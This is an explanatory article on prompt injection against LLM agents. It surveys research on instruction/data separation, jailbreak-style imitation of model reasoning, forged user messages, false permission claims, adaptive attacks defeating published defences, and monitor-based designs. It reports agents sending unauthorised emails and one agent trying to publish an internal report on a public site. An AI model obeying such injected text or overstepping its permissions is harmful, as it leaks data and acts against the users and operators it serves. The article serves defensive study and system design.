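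Next-token prediction does not rule out a learned distinction between instructions and data. If the assistant in a model's training examples consistently ignores commands inside tool results, the model needs to recognise tool results to predict the next token well. But it isn't guaranteed to recognise them every time, whereas a database reliably keeps data separate from commands because it finishes parsing the query before it handles the data.

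Another reason for doubt, according to Schneier, is that people want the data to affect what a language model does. The developer of the name lookup knows in advance exactly how the program will use the name, but the shop's developers use a language model because they can't specify in advance what the agent should do with every ticket. They should use parameterised queries for the agent's lookups, so that nothing the model writes can alter the SQL. But the model would still choose which customer to look up, and a ticket can influence that choice. Even so, Schneier expects that a researcher will someday find a way to separate the two paths.

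### The inseparability argument

Independent researchers Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove mathematically that no mechanism inside a model of the usual design can be guaranteed to prevent every prompt injection. They released their preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, in June 2026.

A model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It uses the same conversion for every token, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in the shop's system prompt as in a stranger's ticket. Depending on the model family, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in a sample of 50,000 user messages.

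The next step concerns attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in the sequence. At each layer, the model computes a weighted sum over the positions it can read. Pant and colleagues split this sum in two:

new vector = Σ αⱼvⱼ (trusted positions) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (untrusted positions)

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from position j, and αⱼ is the weight that position receives. If the shop's instructions receive 70% of the weight and the ticket 30%, the result is a single vector that blends both. The ticket's weight can't be zero everywhere, or the model couldn't respond to the ticket. A stranger's words therefore enter the same calculation that determines whether the model calls a tool.

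Could the model still work out where each piece of information came from? The researchers use a standard result from statistics. Suppose that trusted and untrusted sources are equally common, and that someone sees one internal representation and has to guess its source. The lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how distinguishable the two sources are. It is 0 if both produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if no representation could come from both. The best strategy is to name whichever source produces the observed representation more often, so mistakes happen only where the two overlap. The overlap is 1 − TV, and the guesser is wrong for half of it because the two sources are equally common. If TV is 0.98, the error rate is ½ × 0.02 = 1%. If TV is 0, the error rate is 50%.

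Finally, people can express the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways, for instance by translating it, encoding it or adding meaningless characters. Developers can train a model on only a finite number of these, and a model that handles those correctly may still fail on others. The researchers conclude that guaranteeing correct behaviour requires an architecture that separates instructions from data.

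### What the proof leaves open

The error formula is sound, but it gives an error above zero only if TV is less than 1. This is true for single embeddings, since the word "the" occurs in both kinds of text. But after the first layer, a token's representation also depends on the text before it, including role tags, so the same word can have different representations in the system prompt and in a ticket. Pant and colleagues assume that these later representations also overlap, arguing that otherwise the model could not process user input in the same space as instructions.

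This does not follow, because a model could reserve one number in every vector to record the source and treat the other numbers the same way whatever the source. Trusted and untrusted representations would then never coincide, so TV would be 1 and the formula would give an error rate of zero. Experiments would have to show whether training produces anything like this.

The researchers measured one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. The two groups were furthest apart in the early-middle layers and moved closer again towards the output. But the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy instead of TV, and groups that never overlap can still score below the maximum on that measure. System prompts also differ from user messages in subject and style, so the test did not isolate the effect of source. Probes that compare the same sentence under different role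 tags test that effect more directly.

P describes how often an ideal guesser would misjudge the source of a representation, so even a correct value for P would not be an attack success rate. A model can correctly identify a sentence as coming from a web page and still follow the instruction in it, as happened in a few of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues. It can also misjudge the source of a sentence that contains no instruction. Attackers also don't write average tickets, so Pant and colleagues give a second bound for an attacker who chooses text that is as hard as possible to distinguish from trusted text. They don't calculate the value of this bound for a real model.

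The theorem is about a property called semantic-faithful control, which requires a model to make the same decisions about refusals, tool calls, routing and memory for any two untrusted inputs with the same meaning. In one way this is stricter than resisting injection. If an agent changes Ana Okafor's address with a probability of 97% when she writes in English and 96% when she writes in Spanish, it violates the property even though nobody has attacked it. In another way the property is too lenient, because an agent that obeyed every hostile ticket regardless of its wording would satisfy it. A proof that no model can guarantee this property is therefore not quite a proof about prompt injection.

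The proof's last lines also claim more than it establishes. It shows that a model that behaves correctly on the training examples might still violate the property on some other wording, but concludes that the model does violate it. Other evidence shows that such failures do occur. The researchers cite published work in which adding meaningless strings to harmful requests led several safety-trained models to comply. In their own small test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injection attempts, and only the wording and length of the answers changed. The researchers acknowledge that these changes do not violate the property.

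The theorem does not include a failure rate, so it would apply equally to a model that wrongly obeyed one ticket in a billion and to one that wrongly obeyed every second ticket. But a low rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, ask readers to imagine a memory defence in which the processor refuses to run data only with some probability. Attackers would look for the cases in which it fails.

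Pant and colleagues exempt several designs from the theorem. One uses separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, connected through a narrow interface. Another uses typed attention, which stops untrusted positions from influencing the parts of the model that make control decisions. A third leaves decisions about tools and memory to a policy check outside the model. They also exempt permanent source labels, citing ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings. But elsewhere they write that even perfect knowledge of a token's source would not keep untrusted content out of control decisions, so a label could identify the source without making the model use that information.

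The outside check matters most for an application's builders. The theorem covers the model the kettle shop rents, which is of the usual design, but it doesn't cover ordinary code that decides whether an address may change. The researchers recommend several layers of defence and limits on the damage an attack can do. They compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, which took about three decades and a combination of measures to bring under control. Their argument is a reason not to leave the final decision to the model, but it doesn't show that every application containing such a model must be insecure.

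### Instructions that an agent should follow

Perfect separation would also create problems if it meant that agents never followed instructions found in data. An agent using an unfamiliar tool has to follow its manual. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a problem report on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent finds that the report depends on another one, so it reads and summarises both. The user never mentioned the second report but would probably be pleased. The researchers distinguish this from an attack by where the text that changed the task came from and how much the task changed.

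Many products rely on this flexibility. Tool descriptions supplied through the Model Context Protocol and the add-on "skills" that people write for agents are both instructions from outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares them to scripts that a web page loads while it is open. Browsers can accept new scripts, but they track the address each one came from, apply the site owner's rules about permitted sources, and can confine outside content so that it can't reach the rest of the page. Agents usually lack both reliable information about who wrote an instruction and a dependable way to confine its effects.

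Some developers instead rank sources, as the harmony format does with roles, and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The model can still follow useful instructions from lower-ranked sources, but the ranking helps only if the model notices a conflict. If the developers never thought to forbid sending replies to a second email address, a ticket that asks the shop's agent to do so may not contradict anything in the system prompt.

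A message from a trusted sender can also contain both a request the agent should carry out and one it shouldn't. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested this with 100 email threads. In each thread, a colleague asked the user's assistant to do an internal task the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and to send an outside contact a message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

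The test involved no attacker, and the assistants had not been told at first that outside messages were not allowed, so some of the first results could reflect a reasonable reading of a vague permission. But the test still shows a limit of source labels. Both requests came from the same colleague in the same email, so a rule based only on who wrote the text would have allowed both or blocked both. Stating clearly what the colleague could ask for worked much better.

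Training a model to disregard instructions in data can also make it less likely to report them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave 4,300 emails containing injections to the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B and to SecAlign-70B, a version of it trained to resist injection. They asked both to summarise the emails and report anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, but LLaMA reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. An employee who wants to know about hostile tickets would therefore be worse off with SecAlign.

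### False statements without a command

An outsider can influence an agent without giving it an instruction. If a ticket falsely states that a kettle arrived cracked, the shop's agent may offer a free lid. The agent correctly treats the ticket as data, but the data are false. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that any model that acts on data must let the data influence its output. Outsiders can therefore affect the inputs to a tool call, such as an address or an amount, even if the model never follows their instructions. This resembles return-oriented programming, in which attackers add no instructions of their own.

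Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is genuine. If the agent ignores all such statements, it will also reject refunds that the department head did approve.

They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails to test how models handle such claims. The two emails in a pair differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other had a neutral clause, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. In some runs the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. In others the user had asked for replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email:

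| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, email claims permission | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, email claims permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim raised the rate by only three or four percentage points. The larger failure was that both models often replied when the user had asked only for a summary, regardless of what the email claimed. The system prompt probably contributed by telling the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. Many builders would have the assistant ask first as a safeguard.

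Two detectors of injected text, Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, barely distinguished the two versions. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Low scores are expected because the detectors are designed to find injected instructions and received only the email, which doesn't show whether its recipient had already given permission.

False claims become much more effective when an attacker can revise them. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The researchers had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and 96.7% of the 150 scenarios ended with an unauthorised email. The most common successful method was including a forged earlier message from the user, which worked because the application trusted quoted text as evidence of what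 the user had said. An application could instead look for the original in the user's sent mail, which does not require a better model.

### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a theorem about claims that an agent can't check. Suppose two tickets with the same text ask the kettle shop to change Okafor's address, but Okafor wrote one and an impostor wrote the other. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, it must change the address with the same probability p in both. It then helps the impostor with probability p and turns Okafor away with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. If p is 0.9, nine in ten impostors succeed and one in ten genuine customers is turned away.

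The theorem does not depend on embeddings or attention, and it would also apply to a careful employee who saw only the ticket. A better model can't supply information missing from its input. The theorem also doesn't determine which value of p the shop should choose, because that depends on how common impostors are and how much each mistake costs.

The paper's abstract claims that an adversary can "always construct a context" in which a blocked action looks legitimate, which is more than the proof shows. The theorem applies only where two such indistinguishable situations exist, and the researchers state in the appendix that it doesn't prove they exist in every application. Further checks can remove the ambiguity. For example, the shop could send a code to the phone number already in Okafor's record and change the address only after she enters it. An impostor without her phone would fail this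 check, while Okafor would need perhaps a minute to pass it. The shop might require the code before paying a refund into a new bank account, but not for a free lid.

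## Experiments on whether models can tell instructions from data

A model could in principle keep an internal record of where each token came from, which would weaken the inseparability theorem of Pant and colleagues. Researchers have looked for such a record in models whose weights are public. Other experiments measure how often attacks succeed after developers have tried to make a model separate instructions from data more firmly.

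### What role probes measure

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a token from the model's internal numbers for it. Ye and colleagues built probes that predict a token's role: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning or its answer to the user. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for these probes because the style of the text always matches its tags. Users' questions appear inside user tags, so a probe could score well just by recognising questions.

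To train the probe, the researchers put each passage of plain web text in each of the five kinds of role tag in turn. The words were the same under every tag, so the probe could learn only what the tags change inside the model. For any new token, the trained probe gives a probability for each role.

The researchers first tested the probes on gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, using a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the probe rated the model's reasoning 85% likely to be reasoning, on average, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they then wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% again and was rated only 2% likely to be user text.

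Because the first test used only one conversation, the researchers repeated it with 200 real conversations in four models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This time they put user-written text inside tool tags, which is how a customer's ticket reaches the kettle shop's agent. The probes still assigned the text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

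In system prompts, the probes identified tokens less strongly as system text the further they were from the start of the context window, and adding system tags made no difference. This may explain why other researchers found that models give less priority to the later parts of a long system prompt.

These results show that style can override tags in the internal signal that the probes measure, but they don't prove that the model has lost all information about the tags. The probes were trained on text in a neutral style, so they never had to distinguish style from tags, and the model might still represent the true tag in a form that the probes don't use. The results would matter less if the signal were unrelated to the model's behavior.

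### Whether confusion predicts successful attacks

To test that connection, Ye and colleagues wrote text that imitated a model's own reasoning and inserted it where an outsider could. They first used it as a jailbreak, with 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The imitation reasoning raised the success rate to over 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

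The content of the imitation hardly mattered. Absurd justifications worked in 60% of cases and plausible ones in 63%. But when another model rewrote the text to keep the argument and remove the style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. This is the study's best evidence that the style itself causes the failure.

The researchers also tested indirect prompt injection. An agent had to summarise a web page in which they had hidden an instruction to send out a private file. They kept the instruction the same but surrounded it with 212 framings, some of which claimed it came from the user. They grouped the attempts across 1,000 trials by how strongly the probes classified the instruction as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

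The probes take their reading before the model writes anything, so this is a real prediction. The framing could still have both changed the reading and made the request more persuasive. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing only framings that claimed to come from the user, and found the same trend. They probed models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the largest commercial models behave the same way.

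Explicit markers do affect what models do, so Ye and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that models resist injections by memorising familiar attacks rather than by perceiving roles. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) studied an everyday mistake that involves no attacker. A person pastes in a text to be edited and types a casual remark underneath, and the model works the remark into the edited text. All 20 models they tested made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7% across 300 editing tasks.

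A blank line before the remark did not help. Markers around the pasted text significantly lowered the rate in 19 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19.0% to 2.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 32.0% to 11.7%. Both reached zero when the researchers also told them to leave out anything beyond the markers. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, now marks long pastes in one of its chat boxes. But nobody in this experiment tried to imitate the markers, as an attacker might.

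### Attempts to create a boundary

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to rank their sources. It compares an LLM application to an operating system in which every instruction runs with full privileges. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first version of the method had three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts. The 2026 paper extends the method to five levels and penalises some violations more heavily than others.

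A model that has learned such a ranking depends on the application to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling "a security requirement" because the training also gives more influence to hostile text under a privileged tag. Cline's maintainers mislabelled text in this way when they put the titles of public problem reports directly in Claude's instructions. Training Claude to follow the ranking better would not have corrected the mistake, and might have given the titles more influence.

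StruQ (structured queries) puts the developer's prompt and outside data in separate channels divided by special delimiters, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data channel. The name recalls parameterised queries, but the model learns the separation only from examples.

SecAlign trains a model on inputs that contain both a user's request and an injected instruction. Each input is paired with two answers, one that carries out the request and one that obeys the injection, and training makes the model favour the first. Meta SecAlign, the 70-billion-parameter version, is based on Meta's Llama 3.3 and is the model that reported fewer suspicious emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests.

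ASIDE gives instructions and data different embeddings by applying a fixed 90-degree rotation to the embedding of every untrusted token. It then retrains the whole model to work with this rotation.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed changing attention instead. A model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and the method adds gates to every head. The application labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the message format, and the gates multiply the head's weights by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the label. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

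Suppose a head gives 70% of its weight to the shop's instructions and 30% to a ticket. If the gates multiply these by 1 and 0.1, the weights become 0.70 and 0.03, which rescale to about 96% and 4%. Training sets the gates separately for each head, so heads that help the model follow instructions can give the ticket little weight while other heads still give it more. A gate's value never reaches zero, so the ticket always keeps some influence.

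The method leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For Llama 3.3 70B, it trains 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues also ran the role probes on gpt-oss-20b before and after adding the gates. With the gates, the probes classified tool output much more accurately and labelled injected instructions as user text less often. Role confusion therefore results at least partly from how developers have built and trained current models, and developers can reduce it.

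### How AgentDojo tests an agent

To compare such methods, researchers need a test in which an agent has real work to do and an attacker has something to gain. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one with four simulated settings: an office account with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while a file the agent reads contains an instruction to send money to somebody else.

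Every user task in a setting meets every attacker's goal in that setting. The office has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9, which gives

40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 test cases.

After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether the money moved. The researchers avoided a language model judge because an injection that misled the agent might also mislead the judge.

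AgentDojo reports how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, how many it completes correctly during an attack, and the attack success rate. The attack success rate means little without the other two scores, because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect rate of zero.

In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a detector for injected text lowered the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models were often easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a larger version with over 900 combinations. It also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent is able to carry it out.

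Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed set of attacks would make defences look stronger than they are, because a developer can easily block known attacks without making the model harder to mislead in new ways. They therefore designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks aimed at a specific defence.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The team chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence.

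All the attacks were adaptive. In each, the attacker repeatedly tries a text, looks at the result and revises the text. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to choose the revisions. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress. Search methods keep the most promising texts and have a model vary them. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

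Nine of the ten defences against prompt injection have a reported attack success rate:

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injected text | Over 90% each |
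| PIGuard | Detects injected text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether incoming text distracts a model from a secret task, and the attackers bypassed it every time. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

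Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. As few as 1% of those in AgentDojo worked against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and only 2% worked against Meta SecAlign. On a selected group of scenarios, the search method succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These percentages measure how often a determined attacker with plenty of computing power eventually found something that worked, so the 96% for Meta SecAlign is not the share of hostile emails that would get past it. Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure how hard this was, and they let the attackers see the detectors' confidence scores. Someone who writes to the kettle shop would usually not see whether the agent obeyed, but if they knew which model the shop rents, they could practise on it first.

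The researchers also caution against using their figures to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the attacks found on the public web. Their results mainly undermine the claim that a low score on a fixed test shows that a model is safe from a capable attacker.

### How the attention gates held up

Shilov and colleagues tested their gates a year later with adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones. In one test, they trained a model to write injections against a particular target. The table gives the highest success rate that any of these attackers reached:

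| Target | No defence | SecAlign training | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The fixed attacks in the same test had a 0% success rate against all three versions of gpt-oss-20b, so they did not reveal these differences.

The gates did much better than SecAlign here, but the attack success rates were low partly because the attackers were hard to train. An attacking model learns from its successful attempts, and the one trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded in only 3.2% of them, so it had little to learn from. An attacker trained against SecAlign was more dangerous to the gated model, and one given more time and attempts might do better still.

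The researchers also tried an attack that could use the model's internal numbers, which they refined against the gates. To succeed in half of the cases, it needed about three times as much computing power as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign. That increase is meaningful, but a well-funded attacker could afford it.

The defences also differ in how many tasks the agent can still complete. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 completed 53.7% of tasks without any defence, 67.0% with SecAlign and 58.5% with the gates. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 23.1% to 2.1% with SecAlign and 0.9% with the gates. On AgentDyn, another test of agents, the gates lowered the share of completed tasks from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. With ASIDE, gpt-oss-20b rarely produced a working tool call and completed only 10% of AgentDojo's tasks. Shilov and colleagues had adapted ASIDE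 to that model themselves, so its designers might have achieved better results.

### Injection scores in developers' system cards

The defences in these studies mostly protect models that anyone can download. Commercial developers use their own training methods and report the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps looking for injections that work. In OpenAI's tests, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override system or developer instructions.

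Anthropic's results include tests in which attackers try more than once. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that earlier model. Both models were tested against attacks from the security company Gray Swan, though not necessarily the same ones. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface.

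| Model | Attack success rate | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | 1 / 10 / 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% / 78.6% | 1 / 200 |
| The same, with added safeguards | 57.1% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% / 5.5% | 1 / 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% / 2.0% | 1 / 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's tests | 0.21% | Average per attempt |

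Opus 5 and Astra fail at almost the same rate on a single attempt, but this is weak evidence about which is safer because they faced different attackers. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then tested it with attacks based on GPT-Red, so its score may partly reflect how well it learned to handle that attacker. The comparison of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks is fairer, although Anthropic published it.

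Opus 4.6's resistance also depended heavily on the surrounding application, so a builder could not have predicted it from the model's name alone. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts without any added safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, it failed in most cases, even with safeguards on.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent. This is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a low success rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random.

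### The case for training, and repeated attempts

The best argument for improving the model is that one company can do it for everybody. Suppose 1,000 shops rent the same model and each receives 100 hostile tickets a year. About 500 of these tickets would succeed at Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5%, compared with about 200 at Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, so about 300 fewer shops or customers would be harmed each year. The shops wouldn't have to redesign anything, which many small companies would never do.

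Most attackers also lack the skill and resources that went into the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Khodayari and colleagues found that closed-source models rarely follow the crude injections typical of public web pages. Better defenses are therefore worth having even if an expert can defeat them. A trained model can also use context that a fixed rule would miss, for instance when a colleague's email contains one request that the agent should carry out and one that it shouldn't.

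The argument is weaker against one person who keeps trying. If an attacker sends the kettle shop 500 hostile tickets at Opus 5's rate, and the outcome of each is independent of the others, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 63%.

At 0.5% per ticket, it would be about 92%. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is worth having, but the attacker in this example is still more likely than not to succeed.

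Independence is a strong assumption, and published results show that it can overestimate an attacker's success. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% chance per attempt would imply success in about 99% of cases after 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. For Opus 5, the formula predicts 3.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% in the system card. The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who fails ten times has probably chosen a hard one and will keep failing.

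An attacker who learns from failure can succeed much more often than the formula implies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested emails containing false claims of permission on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the original emails' success rate, 45 independent attempts would have worked in about 26% of scenarios. Rewriting the emails after each failure made them work in nearly all scenarios.

The shop could also watch for a flood of 500 strange tickets, or limit how many one person may send. These application controls make the model's low failure rate more useful, because an attacker limited to five attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success, has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at all. They would help less against an attacker who refines the attack elsewhere and then sends one effective ticket.

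### The cost to faithful reading

A model can avoid obeying a hostile sentence by treating it as ordinary text or by ignoring it. A test that checks only whether the model obeyed would pass both. But a translation that omits every sentence that looks like a command is incomplete, and a support agent that ignores such sentences may miss a customer's request.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta et al., 2026) presents 1,168 tasks that test separately whether a model resists instructions inserted into its data and whether it still processes the inserted text as data. In one task, the model has to list all the universities mentioned in a document, and the researchers have inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California". One that reads it as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford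 out. Other tasks involve counting, translation and editing.

The experiments covered 48 combinations of models, settings and defences. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which the model did not ignore that text.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
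| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

All four defences tested, including SecAlign and ASIDE, made the models safer but also made them ignore more text. No combination came close to 100% on both measures.

However, their definition of fidelity inflates the scores of undefended models. It counts an answer of "California" alone as faithful because the model did not ignore the question. Llama 3.3 properly included the inserted text in its work in 57.1% of cases, and the SecAlign version did so in 70.1%. By this stricter measure, SecAlign improved the model's reading overall. But the SecAlign version also ignored the text in 29.0% of cases, up from 3.5%, and a user is less likely to notice a missing sentence than an answer that makes no sense.

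The pattern was also less clear when the models used tools. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% for security and 72.6% for fidelity, while the undefended Llama 3.3 scored 72.2% and 44.0%, so a better model can score higher on both measures. SecAlign-70B scored 98.0% for security but only 31.7% for fidelity, so it resisted attacks but still ignored a lot of text.

Some of the tendency to ignore inserted text comes from the training examples and can be fixed. Hermon and colleagues gave the smaller SecAlign model further training that rewarded it most for reading the text as data, less for ignoring it and least for obeying it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of this training, the model ignored the text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it in fewer than 1%. Asking models to reason for longer also raised security, by 12.6 percentage points at the highest setting, and hardly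 reduced fidelity.

Training can have side effects even when no untrusted text is present. Shilov and colleagues gave Meta SecAlign school mathematics problems together with one solved example to show what kind of answer to give. Its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 93.7% for the original Llama, because it often answered the example instead of the new problem. In a longer conversation, it wrote a recipe for a Thai dish and then went back to cooking when the user asked about something else. The gated model avoided these errors, but the gates reduced how often gpt-oss-20b flagged suspicious instructions in emails it was asked to summarise. It flagged 11.0% of those instructions without the gates and 3.1% with them.

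How much text a model should ignore depends on what mistakes cost. Hermon and colleagues show that an application should drop a suspicious sentence when the probability that it is hostile exceeds

cost of losing a genuine sentence ÷ (cost of losing a genuine sentence + cost of obeying a hostile one).

If dropping a genuine sentence costs the kettle shop £1 and obeying a hostile one costs £99, the shop should drop any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being hostile. A translation agency with these costs reversed should keep a sentence unless the chance that it is hostile is more than 99%. Both companies may rent the same model, whose maker doesn't know either company's costs. Hermon and colleagues therefore recommend defences that each builder can make stricter or more lenient.

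## The case for treating the model as an untrusted component

An operating system runs programs whose behaviour it cannot predict. When a photo editor tries to open a file, the system runs the same permission check whether the editor is well written, faulty or malicious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, argues that applications should treat their models the same way.

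In this design, the model only proposes actions. A reference monitor outside the model checks each protected action against a policy before it happens. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can add permissions to it. The parts that must work correctly, which the paper calls the trusted computing base, include the monitor, the policy and the operating system underneath, but not the model. Suppose a hostile ticket leads the kettle shop's agent to request another customer's record, and the monitor blocks the request. By the paper's definition, this is not a security violation, even though the model followed the ticket's instructions.

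The same check also works when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked this. A fixed rule against sending internal reports to public sites would also have blocked it, whether the cause was the model's mistake or a hostile instruction.

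The researchers want the security argument to hold for any model. If the kettle shop switched to a cheaper model that followed instructions in more of the hostile tickets, the agent would misbehave more often, but the worst it could do would stay the same.

### Five principles at the kettle shop

Under least privilege, the agent would have only what it needs for Okafor's ticket: her record, old tickets about similar faults and a way to email her. But the shop's single database account covers every customer. To narrow this access, the application could take the customer number from the ticket system and refuse to look up anyone else, whatever number the model supplies.

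Complete mediation means that every protected action goes through the monitor. The shop could check each email and each database change but overlook that the employee's browser loads any image address in the agent's reply. Data could then leave in an image address without going through the monitor.

The trusted parts also need protection from the agent. Suppose the shop keeps its list of approved email addresses in the database that the agent updates. A hostile ticket could lead the agent to add an address to the list, and the monitor would then approve emails to that address. The shop should keep the list somewhere the agent can't change it.

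Secure information flow concerns what happens to data after the agent has legitimately obtained it. The agent may look up Okafor's record, and it may email another customer who asks about a toaster, but it shouldn't include Okafor's address in that email. One way to enforce this is information flow control, in which the application labels the record as Okafor's, tracks the label as the data moves, and blocks any email that would send the data to somebody else.

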